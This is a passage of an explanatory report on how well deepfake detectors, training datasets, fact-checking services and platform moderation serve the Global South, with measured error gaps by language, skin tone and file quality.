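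| Itisaar | Developed with the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur | BOOM had access in 2024 | BOOM, India, 2024 |

A small organisation that cannot pay for a commercial detector can use a free one or ask a university for help, but free tools can be much worse. In a case from Mexico, journalists had an original picture of President López Obrador and a version manipulated to make him appear to pose with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Free online detectors gave conflicting answers, and one flagged the authentic picture as AI-generated. More advanced tools, which the journalists reached only through WITNESS, settled the question with high confidence. Local journalists and civil society groups rarely have such access, according to anlen. A fact-checker's budget can therefore determine the verdict, though one case can't show how often free and advanced tools disagree.

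### What became of TrueMedia

TrueMedia was the most ambitious attempt to offer a good detector for free. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, founded it as a non-profit for the 2024 elections. Its detector combined TrueMedia's own models with those of partner organisations. Journalists outside the United States also used it, as BOOM did for the Maharashtra voice notes. TrueMedia analysed more than 60,000 images, videos and audio clips in less than a year, according to its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025).

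TrueMedia.org's deepfake detector went offline in mid-January 2025. Etzioni cited the high cost of maintaining it, according to GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector*. The group had considered raising more money or becoming a for-profit company, but neither suited its charter. Two weeks after the shutdown, it published its models, its website's source code and a bot for checking posts on X, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, even commercially (*Open source release*, 2025).

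Journalists had lost the service, although anyone could now download its models. To use them, a newsroom in Jakarta would have needed an engineer to install them, computers powerful enough to run them, and someone to retrain them as new generators appeared. Later in 2025, Georgetown University's school of public policy took over the development and planned to bring the service back that year, GeekWire reported. By October 2026 the platform was free and open source but still in a test phase. Users had to request access, and it analysed images and audio, with video still "to come", according to TrueMedia's *Tools*. The university promises that a human checks every decision a model makes, which should catch some errors but also limits how many files the service can handle.

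### Recordings of speech

Fact-checkers in India and Nigeria struggled most with audio. Developers can train a detector only on the recordings they have. In June 2026, Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues audited 39 published datasets of real and fake speech in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*. Twenty-five contain a single language, usually English or Chinese, six contain two, and eight contain more.

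Some of the eight multilingual datasets cover a large number of languages, but broader datasets often have fewer recordings in each language. The table shows the average number of recordings per language in the four datasets that cover the most languages.

| Dataset | Languages | Recordings | Average per language | Terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| MLAAD (version 9) | 51 | 298,000 | 5,800 | No commercial use |
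| SpeechFake | 46 | 3,338,508 | 72,600 | Commercial use allowed |
| SynHate | 37 | 134,797 | 3,600 | Described as public, but not obtainable from the links given |
| MLADDC | 20 | 400,000 | 20,000 | Commercial use allowed |

By comparison, ASVspoof 5, a standard dataset in one language, has just over a million recordings. Staněk and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fewer than 80,000 samples can be too few to train a modern detector in some settings, and all four averages fall below that. The comparison is a little unfair, because developers can train on many languages at once, and a speech generator may leave some of the same traces in all of them. Still, a company that wants to sell a multilingual detector has fewer datasets to choose from than one would expect from the headline numbers, because it is not allowed to use MLAAD and may not be able to get SynHate.

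The datasets are also less independent than they look, because few teams record real speech themselves. Most take it from a few existing collections, especially LJSpeech, VCTK and AISHELL, and several others derived from LibriVox, a library of audiobooks read by volunteers. LJSpeech contains one woman reading aloud in English.

This matters because researchers usually check whether a detector works on unfamiliar material by training it on one dataset and testing it on another. If both datasets took their real speech from LJSpeech, the detector may have learned to recognise that woman's voice, microphone and room as "real" without learning much about fakes. It would then do well on the second dataset too, and its developers would conclude that it copes with new material, even though the test included nothing as unfamiliar as a telephone call in Hausa. Staněk and colleagues could not measure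 the overlap exactly because many dataset makers do not record which speakers or passages they took. Their map of shared sources therefore shows that there is a risk of error, but not how large the error is.

Developers often lack the labels they need to check whether a detector treats groups of speakers equally. Only 19 of the 39 published datasets in the audit state how many speakers they have and label both men and women. Labels for accent and age are almost entirely missing. Companies may have better private datasets, but outsiders cannot check them.

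Some of the work to broaden the data comes from the Global South. Indian researchers made SynHate and MLADDC. Two 2025 collections, which are not among the 39, focus on languages that the older datasets neglected. IndicSynth has synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages, and SEA-Spoof has real and fake speech in six languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. African languages are less well covered. Richard Ngamita, the founder of Thraets, a civic technology group that studies digital threats in Africa and elsewhere, told WIRED that most of the African data his team had was on paper. Thraets had begun to collect possible deepfakes from across the continent, which academics could use to diversify their training data.

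### Faces and video

Face datasets have a similar imbalance. Developers use Flickr-Faces-HQ, a popular set of real portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, to train image generators and to supply authentic pictures for testing detectors. Nearly 70% of the people in it are white and 4.2% are Black, according to figures cited by Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) in *Beyond Generation*. They picked the 50 real faces for their own experiment by hand to avoid reproducing the imbalance. Researchers at the University of Southern California, whose work anlen cites, found that white faces also predominate in popular deepfake detection datasets.

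The dominance of English in video datasets is hard to correct, even for people who try. Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) created the *BabelFake* dataset to correct it, but the dataset covers only five languages, all of them European: English, German, Italian, French and Spanish. They paid 496 volunteers to record themselves at home by webcam, then produced about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video methods and four voice-cloning programs. The volunteers agreed to have deepfakes of them made and released, while most older datasets use footage of people who never agreed to this.

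BabelFake's five languages are all European, but its participants came from 45 countries, including South Africa, and people across Africa and Latin America vote in countries where English, French or Spanish is an official language. A detector trained on BabelFake might therefore be of some use in Senegal or Bolivia, although the dataset contains no Wolof or Quechua. It also lacks Hindi, Indonesian and Swahili. The faces are 72.2% white, 11.1% mixed, 8.7% Black and 3.6% Asian. The white share is slightly higher than in Flickr-Faces-HQ, and only about 18 participants are Asian, although most of the world's people live in Asia.

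ILLUSION, an Indian dataset by researchers at the Jodhpur institute that helped to develop Itisaar, has a multilingual video section in 26 languages. Segna and colleagues count 100 real and 125 fake clips in that section, fewer than nine per language on average, whereas BabelFake has at least 74,000 clips in each of its five languages. A developer could use ILLUSION to spot a gross failure in a neglected language, but 225 clips are far too few to train a detector.

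### Who publishes the research

Countries in the global South produce much of the published research on deepfakes, though publishing research is not the same as having the capacity to detect them. *Unveiling Trends in Deepfake Research* (Paul and Dutta, 2025) counted 1,548 publications on deepfakes from 2018 to 2023 in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Researchers in China contributed to 385 of them, those in the United States to 258 and those in India to 223. Italy was fourth with 65. Pakistan had 47, as many as Singapore and more than Canada, France or Germany. Eight of the ten most productive institutions were Chinese, and the other two were in Singapore and South Korea.

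A later count had the same main result. *A Decade of Deepfake Research in the Generative AI Era, 2014–2024* (Acim, Boukhlif and colleagues, 2025), by a team in Morocco, examined 410 articles from a different database, Web of Science. China had the most articles and India the second most, ahead of the United States, based on the country of the corresponding author (usually the person responsible for the paper).

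Both counts have weaknesses. Paul and Dutta searched for the word "deepfake", so they included papers on ethics and on making deepfakes, and missed work by speech researchers who use the term "spoofing" instead. Acim and colleagues searched more broadly and included work on fake news, but they kept only English-language articles, which probably understates China's lead. Their database also has fewer conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. Neither count measures influence. In Paul and Dutta's data, American papers had about 20 citations each and Chinese papers about nine.

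Publication counts vary widely within the South. Iraq was twentieth in Paul and Dutta's ranking with 21 publications. Indonesia and every country in Africa and Latin America fell outside the top 20, so none of them can have had more than 21 in six years. India's total is small relative to its population, at about 0.16 publications per million people, compared with 0.27 in China and 0.76 in the United States. But the absolute number is probably the better guide for a journalist who needs to call a specialist, and India has many more specialists than Nigeria or Indonesia.

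### Why papers do not become usable tools

Some detection research evidently does not reach newsrooms. China leads in research, but none of the fact-checks from Indonesia, India or Africa described so far names a Chinese detector. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit has used American detectors, although India is among the three largest producers of papers.

Part of the explanation is that academics make their names by beating earlier methods on a standard dataset. Staněk and colleagues note that the makers of speech datasets designed them mainly for such comparisons. A model can top the rankings without giving fact-checkers what they need, which is a web page where they can upload a file, an answer that day, and a reason they can give their readers. It may also fail on the poor copies they usually have to check.

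Licences are another obstacle. Eight of the 39 speech datasets have no licence, so it is unclear whether anyone may build a product on them, and four of the 33 public ones forbid commercial use. A university team can publish a paper using such data, but a start-up in Lagos would take a legal risk by selling radio stations a detector built on it.

The biggest obstacle is probably the cost of maintaining a detector after its paper is published. Someone has to collect fakes from each new generator, retrain and retest the model, and pay for the computers that run it. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* warns that detectors without substantial funding and institutional support will get worse over time. TrueMedia closed after a single election year despite having well-known leadership, partners and a donor.

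Some research does reach users. Siwei Lyu, one of the most cited and best-connected authors in Paul and Dutta's data, leads the laboratory behind DeepFake-O-Meter, which Mafindo used on the Sri Mulyani clip. The institute in Jodhpur likewise brought its research to users with Itisaar. In both cases a university stayed involved after publication. Indian research can lead to Indian tools, but only if someone pays for the work that follows publication.

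### Two services for hard cases

Fact-checkers who can't resolve a case themselves can try to pass it to specialists. WITNESS launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 because its partners lacked reliable tools. India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened a year later with support from Meta. It is part of the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an association of Indian fact-checking organisations.

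| | Rapid Response Force | Deepfakes Analysis Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Run from | United States | India |
| Who may submit | Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups | Anyone, through a WhatsApp number |
| Who examines | Volunteer forensic specialists with their own tools | Its own staff, with commercial detectors and outside specialists |
| Languages | Depends on which specialists are available | English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu at launch |

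The Indian unit accepts clips from the public, so it can find fakes that circulate only in private messages, but it must also sort through everything people send. The Force takes a small number of difficult files. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* describes its remit as files that could contribute to violence or affect democracy or human rights. A voter in Ghana cannot use the Force directly and needs a journalist to take up the case.

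The Force's work goes largely to the regions it was meant for. In its first two years or so, African partners supplied 30% of the cases it analysed, Asian and European partners 28% each, and Latin American partners 14%, according to WITNESS. Audio made up 64% of the cases. The overview gives no total, but all its percentages fit a total of 36 cases to within a percentage point, as they would some larger totals. If the total was 36, African partners supplied about 11 cases. Gregory told WIRED in 2024 that the Force received a "huge number" of cases and already struggled to handle them as quickly as journalists needed. Many requests may therefore never have reached a specialist. In its *Expression of interest* form for people interested in joining, WITNESS said any expansion would depend on its resources and those of its partners.

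Neither service seems to publish how long it takes on average to reach a verdict. The specialists' findings in the Thiagarajan case took more than two months, including the journalists' time. PRNigeria took about a day to reach a verdict on the Obi call, and its verdict was right. The Force, which was slower and more cautious, also examined a leaked conversation between Nigerian public figures. This was almost certainly the same call, since the recording the Force cites appeared online on the day the call emerged. Its experts could not reach a conclusion with AI detection tools because of the compression, low quality and background music, and they were right about these limits of the software.

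*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes cases that show why such work is slow. To check a recording in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure supposedly discussed his influence over the media, one team cloned his voice with AI and compared the clone with the recording. In another Bolivian case, the file was a recording of an alleged WhatsApp conversation being played on a second device. A linguist who was a native Spanish speaker studied the rhythm and grammar of a supposed recording of the former president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. Wojciak and anlen add that specialists sometimes did not know the language or local context of a file, so they had to rely on the software alone and could not tell when it was wrong. This is indirect evidence that few of the specialists come from countries such as Cambodia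 or Libya, because more of them would then have understood Khmer or Libyan Arabic, two of the languages that the tools also lacked.

Fact-checkers often want a detailed analysis from the specialists as well as a verdict. Some asked for one of a plainly fake video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, so they could show readers how they knew it was fake. By March 2026, a third of the Force's cases involved the liar's dividend or similar denials of real events, according to WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026). These cases take even longer because the specialists also have to rule out other kinds of deception, such as an impersonator.

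### Thraets in 2024, and what has changed

Ngamita, who works in Ghana, told WIRED that his group, Thraets, could hardly build its own detector because it lacked the computing power even to run the models it was considering. He said commercial tools like Reality Defender's could cost too much and free ones were inaccurate, so Thraets sent suspicious files to a partner university in Europe.

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the Tech Global Institute, a think tank that works on technology policy in the Global South, told the magazine that sending files elsewhere meant waiting at least a few weeks for a confident answer, and that the damage was done by then. She was speaking of such arrangements in general, so the European university may have taken more or less time. She also doubted that detection deserved so much of the available money, and wanted more of it to go to news outlets and civil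 society groups that people trust. Two cases give her objection some support. GhanaFact assessed the Bawumia recording in three days, and a Nigerian newsroom exposed the Tinubu video by finding the original, which took knowledge of Nigerian social media and very little computing power.

Not every difficult clip now requires weeks of waiting. Dubawa could test the Tinubu voice notes itself instead of sending them to a university. Ngamita's complaint about computing power is harder to resolve. TrueMedia's models have been free to download since January 2025, so a group like Thraets no longer has to build a detector from scratch, but it still needs the computing power to run one. Several teams in the Force also updated their models to handle background noise after a series of cases from Sudan, India and Nigeria that had it.

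The most direct attempt to move expertise closer to its users is in Brazil. According to WITNESS's *Reality Check* news page, WITNESS launched its first regional Rapid Response Force there with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts on 24 September 2026, ten days before the first round of the general election. Language should be less of a problem for this team than for the global one. But Brazil already had much of what the team needed. Earlier in the year, Aos Fatos, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, identified at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters giving street interviews about two presidential candidates. Africa, which had sent the global Force the largest share of its cases, had no regional team when the Brazilian one opened.

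## Do detectors work worse on the faces, languages and phones of the Global South?

Detectors often do work worse on material from the Global South, but the measured difference ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, and region is rarely the only thing that differs between the tests. In the best-known statement of the problem, Sam Gregory of WITNESS told WIRED in 2024 that most tools on the market could offer 85% to 90% confidence about whether AI had made something, but that this fell sharply for material from somewhere like Bangladesh or Senegal, where the people shown are not white or do not speak English. This was an expert's estimate, and the article gives no figure for the drop, but researchers have since measured parts of the drop.

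### How distribution shift causes errors

A detector can learn any pattern that separates real files from fake ones in its training data, even one that has nothing to do with forgery. For example, if the real recordings are audiobooks, it can learn to treat a quiet background as a sign that a recording is real. It would then label a real recording from a busy market as fake.

Changes in language, skin tone, recording quality or generator can cause this kind of distribution shift, but they tend to produce different errors. A new generator may leave traces that the detector was not trained to recognise, so fakes pass as real. An unfamiliar accent or face can make authentic material seem unusual, so the detector flags it as fake. Compression can cause both errors because it erases some traces of forgery and adds distortions that resemble others.

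*AUDDT* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing speech detectors, reports that the researchers' detector classified as fake 82% of the real speech that had been cleaned up with enhancement software. The detector had apparently learned to treat traces of neural-network processing as proof of forgery. A journalist who removes noise from a genuine recording before checking it could therefore cause a false alarm.

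### Equal error rate

Most studies of speech detectors report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. At an EER of 10%, the detector wrongly flags 10% of real files and misses 10% of fakes. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. Studies of faces and video more often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

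Both measures can hide errors caused by using a fixed threshold. Researchers find the EER threshold after they know which test files are fake, and they can find a new one for each language. A fact-checker in Dhaka usually has to use the developer's threshold. If a detector scored every Bengali recording, real or fake, 20 points too high, its EER for Bengali would not change, but the fact-checker would see many more false alarms.

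### South and Southeast Asian speech

*Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, June 2026) reports one of the largest measured drops in detector performance. It introduces SEA-CF, a dataset of real and fake speech in Tamil, Hindi, Thai, Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. The researchers made the fakes by passing real recordings through neural codecs, programs that compress speech into a series of codes and then rebuild the sound. Some recent voice generators use the same codecs to produce speech, so their output should contain similar traces.

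The researchers first trained AASIST, a widely used detector design, on an older set of codec fakes in English and Chinese. They then added speech in the six languages to the training data and trained several detectors, including their own, GARUDA, on the mixture.

| Detector | Training languages | EER on English and Chinese | EER on the six Asian languages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AASIST | English and Chinese | 6.76% | 28.13% |
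| AASIST | English, Chinese and the six | 8.16% | 15.74% |
| GARUDA, fully tuned | English, Chinese and the six | 1.68% | 2.78% |

Local training data reduced AASIST's errors by almost half, but the retrained detector still made about twice as many errors on the six languages as on English and Chinese. GARUDA nearly closed this gap, and its EER was only 3.17% on codecs absent from its training data. With only a quarter of the training data, GARUDA's EER on the six languages rose to 8.29%.

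Phukan and colleagues attribute the original failure to differences in sounds, tones and rhythm, but their experiment cannot separate these from differences in recording conditions. The speech in the older dataset came from two standard research collections, while some of the Malay speech in SEA-CF came from YouTube. The results also average all six languages together, so a detector could do well in Hindi and very badly in Thai without the difference showing.

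The fakes in SEA-CF are laboratory resyntheses, in which the same speaker says the same words as in the original, so it is debatable whether they should count as fakes. AUDDT says a good detector should label resynthesised speech as real, because neither the words nor the voice has changed. Training on SEA-CF teaches a detector to label it as fake. A low error rate on SEA-CF therefore shows that a detector can recognise codec traces in these languages, but is only indirect evidence that it would catch a clone of a politician's voice.

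### The effect of language alone

The effect of language is easier to isolate when the generators stay the same. *SpeechFake* (2025) trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages, using only generators already included in their training. After 20 rounds of training, both did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar languages, particularly French and Hindi. Language therefore has some effect of its own, but the result for French shows that this effect does not simply follow national wealth.

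After 50 rounds, AASIST still had a significant gap, while the other detector, built on a speech model pretrained on recordings in many languages, did well in most languages. Such pretraining does not always help. In *HQ-MPSD* (2025), a detector built on a model pretrained on 128 languages was trained only on English fakes and did poorly in seven other languages. These were partial fakes, which mix real and synthetic speech and may be harder to generalise from.

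Detectors also seem to work worse on languages that differ more from those they were trained on. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used the same six languages as SEA-CF, training detectors on some and testing them on the rest in every possible combination, and detection became harder as the difference grew. The AUDDT results likewise suggest that what a detector learns may transfer to closely related languages but not to unrelated ones. If this holds more widely, Indonesian data would help protect Malay speakers but would do less for speakers of Hausa.

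Detectors trained on English do not always work best on English. *SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) used European Parliament speeches by 25 men and 25 women in Czech, English, French, German and Spanish. It produced 236,000 fakes with four voice generators and tested five detectors. English had the lowest equal error rate (EER) for only one detector, and German had the highest for three. Four of the five detectors had their highest EER on speakers aged 70 or over, and for one of those four it was 10%, compared with 6% on speakers under 40. Error rates also tended to be lower for women's voices than for men's, although the difference was statistically clear for only three detectors.

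The dataset has only ten speakers per language, so a few unusual voices could have affected these results. It also contains no language from Africa or Asia, so it cannot show whether detectors work worse for the Global South. It does show that differences between languages can arise even among experienced speakers in a rich region.

There is very little evidence on African languages. *DeepFense* (2026) compares detectors in 23 languages, including Swahili. In Swahili, detectors that used one family of speech models to process the sound had an equal error rate (EER) of about 15%, while detectors that used two other models had an EER of about 2%. The training data was the same, so the difference came from the choice of speech model. When trained on codec fakes instead, every detector did worst in German, with an EER of 29% to 36%.

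The newest results suggest that a good detector can eliminate the gap on research data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a developer's November report on its own detector, covers 13 languages from the SpeechFake collection. The EER was 0.44% in English, 0.35% in Chinese and no more than 0.10% in the other languages, apart from Icelandic, which had too few real recordings for a reliable result. Hindi, one of the languages that had been difficult for detectors before, was not tested. The test used files from a research collection, not voice notes forwarded through a messaging app, so it does not support the developer's calculation that a platform handling voice notes in these languages would miss about one fake in 1,200.

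### Skin tone and ethnicity

Studies of faces more consistently find that detectors work worse on dark-skinned people. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews earlier work that found sizeable gaps between racial groups in three popular detectors and lower performance on darker skin in other leading systems.

*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) compared ten existing detectors on 329,309 real and AI-made face images, grouped by sex and by light, medium or dark skin. For each detector, it measured the gap between skin-tone groups in the share of fakes caught and in the share of real faces wrongly flagged. The larger of these two gaps ranged from 6.5 to 19.9 percentage points across the ten detectors.

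False positives were highest for dark-skinned people. One detector flagged up to 33% of their real photographs as fake, compared with about 9% in the group where it did best. Such an error would help a politician dismiss authentic footage, because the detector would seem to support the denial.

Many researchers blame unbalanced training data, but a shortage of dark faces cannot be the whole explanation. Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, call imbalance a principal cause and point to collections that overrepresent white faces. In the data Ezeakunne and colleagues used, however, light-skinned men were the smallest training group, with about 4,600 images, while medium-skinned women had about 485,000. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) also reports no strong link between a detector's biases and the balance of its training set, and found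 that different detectors had different biases on the same images.

Ezeakunne and colleagues suggest that detectors use skin texture as a false clue. They made heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced each result, and for two older detectors these were broad areas of skin. The paper shows maps for only one image per group, so they illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it.

The researchers' remedy further supports the idea. In a small trial, sampling all groups equally during training, with no other change, reduced the skin-tone gap only from 6.6 to 5.6 points. They then penalised differences in false positives and pushed the detector towards clues that worked for every group, which cut the gap to 2.0 points. In the full experiment, the gap fell to 0.7 points and the detector became more accurate overall. No group had a false positive rate above 3.4%.

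That is almost a complete fix on this benchmark, but the fix was less complete on some of the image collections the benchmark draws from. On FaceForensics++, an older collection, the new detector still had a 24-point gap between groups defined by sex and skin tone, less than half the gap of its closest competitor.

Skin tone is also a poor stand-in for region. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), detectors were right about 81.6% of faces that software classified as African American, 87.2% of Indian faces, 87.6% of white faces and 88.9% of Asian faces. If these figures are typical, detectors work less well on Black people's faces but not on those of most people in Asia. However, the groups may have been very small. The African American score of 81.58% would result from 31 correct answers out of 38, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

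### Compression, noise and cheap phones

Compression discards detail that people hardly notice but that contains many of the traces detectors need. anlen and Wojciak report that some specialists in WITNESS's Rapid Response Force refused to take on files of such poor quality as the supposed video of the Philippine president taking cocaine. Refusing was probably wiser than giving a score that looked precise.

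Audio is also harder to analyze when sounds overlap. The Force received a recording of a supposed phone call in which an Indian politician and a YouTube influencer talked over each other, and one voice can mask signs of manipulation in another. Loud music had a similar effect in a clip attributed to the president of Georgia. Results were more reliable for a clip attributed to the president of Russia because it had one speaker and no background noise. File quality explains the difference between these cases better than geography does.

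In a case from Ghana, the specialists had difficulty with a video of a politician because of both his darker skin and the video's heavy compression. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each contributed.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports separate tests of noise and language on a detector trained on Chinese. When researchers added background noise at a tenth of the power of the speech, the detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 0.83% to 16.24%. Including noisy recordings in the training data reduced it to 2.55%. The detector's performance declined only modestly on English fakes, so noise did more damage than a change of language in this study.

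Cheap phones could be a separate regional problem. Richard Ngamita of Thraets told WIRED that the inexpensive models common in Africa take lower-quality photos and videos, which make detectors less accurate. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by recording the same scenes on cheap and expensive phones and comparing detectors' accuracy on the recordings.

### What higher error rates do to alarms

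Even moderate increases in error can make a detector's alarms almost worthless when fakes are uncommon. Suppose people submit 2,000 clips, of which 100 (5%) are fake and 1,900 are real. The first row of the table shows a detector in familiar conditions, and the last row shows the same detector after a distribution shift. The rows between them change one error rate at a time.

| Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
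|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 70% | 5% | 70 | 95 | 42% |
| 90% | 20% | 90 | 380 | 19% |
| 70% | 20% | 70 | 380 | 16% |

Nearly all of the decline comes from false positives. This makes the findings on dark-skinned faces especially worrying, because a detector can catch as many fakes as before and still become useless if it flags too many real people. Missed fakes also become more common, rising from about one in 180 of the clips that pass in familiar conditions to about one in 50 after the shift.

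The same calculation can be applied to the SEA-CF results. Suppose again that 5% of clips are fake, and that each threshold is set where the two error rates are equal. With AASIST trained on English and Chinese, 42% of alarms would be correct in those languages and 12% in the six Asian languages. About 65% of GARUDA's alarms in the six would be correct, so a person would still need to check them.

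### Do detectors fail everywhere?

One objection to the regional account is that detectors do badly on real-world material wherever it comes from. The strongest evidence is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the TrueMedia team's test collection of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of TrueMedia and social media had flagged as suspicious. The collection includes 52 languages but is 78.7% English, and about 55% of the people in a sample of the visual material appeared to be white.

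On this material, the average AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the tests their developers had used. AASIST fell from almost 100% to 43%, which is worse than guessing. The material is mostly in English, so language cannot be the main cause of the drop.

The best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of audio files and 78% of videos. If Gregory was talking about accuracy, his estimate was about right for audio and too high for video. The audio result is somewhat inflated, because the team had relied partly on commercial detectors to decide which of the hardest recordings were fake.

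Chandra and colleagues then retrained the free detectors on part of the collection and looked for patterns in the remaining errors. Accuracy was 7.2% lower on non-English audio than on English. Background noise was associated with a 7.7% drop. Music, which forgers often add, was associated with a 17.9% drop and made the detectors miss many more fakes. The researchers found no significant effect of skin colour, but the image detectors were so inaccurate that a real effect might not have shown.

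*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) also supports the objection. Its tests used real speech from settings such as meetings, audiobooks, interviews and social media, and the detectors failed worst on the kinds of recording attackers are most likely to exploit.

New generators can affect detectors even more. Segna and colleagues tested 11 versions of existing detectors on BabelFake, their collection in five European languages, and no language was consistently the hardest. For most detectors, the AUC for white and non-white people differed by less than four points. The detector that did best overall had the largest gap, 6.4 points. Its AUC was 97% on one type of fake and 44% on another, in which the forger had altered the mouth but kept the real voice.

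The table compares the effects of language or ethnicity with those of other factors in the same experiments.

| Experiment | Difference by language or ethnicity | Difference by another factor |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, accuracy of retrained audio detectors | 7% lower on non-English speech | 18% lower with background music |
| Staněk and colleagues, EER of one detector | 8 points between languages | 24 points between voice generators |
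| Segna and colleagues, AUC of one detector | 6 points between languages, 6 between white and non-white people | 53 points between types of fake |

These comparisons support the objection, but two of the three involve only European languages, and Deepfake-Eval-2024 groups all non-English speech together, so the 7% drop could be the average of a small drop in Spanish and a very large one in Bengali. The 21-point penalty on SEA-CF suggests that the effect can be much larger when the languages differ more from those in the training data, although some of the penalty may come from recording conditions.

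The effects of file quality and region are also hard to separate outside the laboratory. Compression harms detection as much in Toronto as in Lagos, but a larger share of suspicious clips may be compressed where people share political material mainly through WhatsApp. Developers anywhere can train a detector to cope with noise and compression, which would benefit every country, but if language is the cause of poor detection, someone has to collect local recordings.

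### How large is the regional penalty?

Older detectors trained mainly on English and Chinese, or on popular face datasets, commonly perform 5 to 20 percentage points worse on unfamiliar languages and dark-skinned faces. With the best recent methods, the gap is about one point or less on research data, but nobody has shown that it is equally small on clips that have passed through several phones and apps.

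Many places have no estimate. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan language with its own error rate in any of these experiments, and none of them has a separate figure for Burmese, Khmer, Hausa or Wolof. It is also unknown whether the effects of language, skin tone and compression add up or make each other worse, as they may have in the Ghanaian video.

The most important gap is in the evidence on the commercial tools that fact-checkers use. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models from suppliers that included Hive, Hiya and Reality Defender, but their contracts barred them from revealing which supplier got which score, and they did not break these models' results down by language. A newsroom in Jakarta or Abuja therefore cannot learn from their study how often its detector is wrong about local speech. Dubawa checked Hiya's tool on two genuine speeches by President Tinubu, but two recordings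 are far too few to give an error rate.

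## How do platforms divide moderation and fact-checking among countries and languages?

Few voters run clips through a detector, so whether they see a warning depends mostly on the platform, its moderators and the fact-checkers it pays. The best-known figures on how a platform divides this work among countries come from Facebook documents leaked in 2021 and are now dated. The Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook's staff and contractors spent more than 3.2 million hours in 2020 finding, labelling or removing false and misleading material. Only 13% of that time went to material from outside the United States. The New York Times reported that the budget was split the same way, with 87% going to the United States, although North America had only about 10% of daily users. A North American user therefore received roughly 60 times as much of this work as a user elsewhere. Facebook objected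 that the figures left out its third-party fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States. No comparable worldwide figure seems to have become public since.

### Moderators by language

Most newer figures come from the EU, whose Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report at least twice a year on their moderators and the languages they know, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. In the latest reports, for the first half of 2026, TikTok listed 3,738 moderators for the EU. That is 64 more than six months earlier but 41% below the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, according to Social Media Today. The same outlet reports that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900, and that the company has outlined plans to replace human moderators with AI systems. Both companies now have at least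 50,000 EU users for each moderator. The EU reports give no staffing figures for TikTok's users in South America (about 228 million) or the Asia-Pacific region (460 million).

Breakdowns of moderators by language are much harder to use than the totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), an audit of eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, found that a moderator who knows several languages may be counted once under each. Meta listed all its moderators as proficient in English, though only 4% work exclusively in it. X listed more English speakers than it had moderators. YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators and did not explain what they do. Language-agnostic moderators can probably recognise a nude image, but they cannot judge what a deepfaked politician is saying.

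Older reports show the imbalance among languages more clearly. In its first report, from late 2023, X listed 2,294 moderators for English, 20 for Spanish and 12 for Arabic. English speakers also post more, so *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* used reports from 2023 and 2024 to compare staff with the estimated amount of content in each language. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had only 7% to 9% as many moderators per unit of content as English. The same research found that 16 million X users in the EU had no moderator for their national language, The Media Leader reports. In 2024, TikTok had no moderators dedicated to Maltese or Irish, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024).

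The EU reports need not give moderator numbers for Indonesian, Hindi, Hausa or Swahili, because the law requires them only for the official languages of member states. Companies sometimes volunteer a little more. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) mentions that TikTok named Turkish and Arabic as other languages its EU staff cover, but naming a language does not show how many moderators work in it. The figures for Spanish and Portuguese are of limited use for assessing moderation in Mexico or Brazil, because Meta uses some of those moderators for material from outside the EU and does not say how they divide their time.

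The number of human moderators also matters less than it used to. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and software made 94.1% of those removals without human review. It therefore matters how often the software is wrong in a given language, such as Swahili. The EU asks platforms for error rates by language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok, LinkedIn and Snapchat gave them by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of users' posts.

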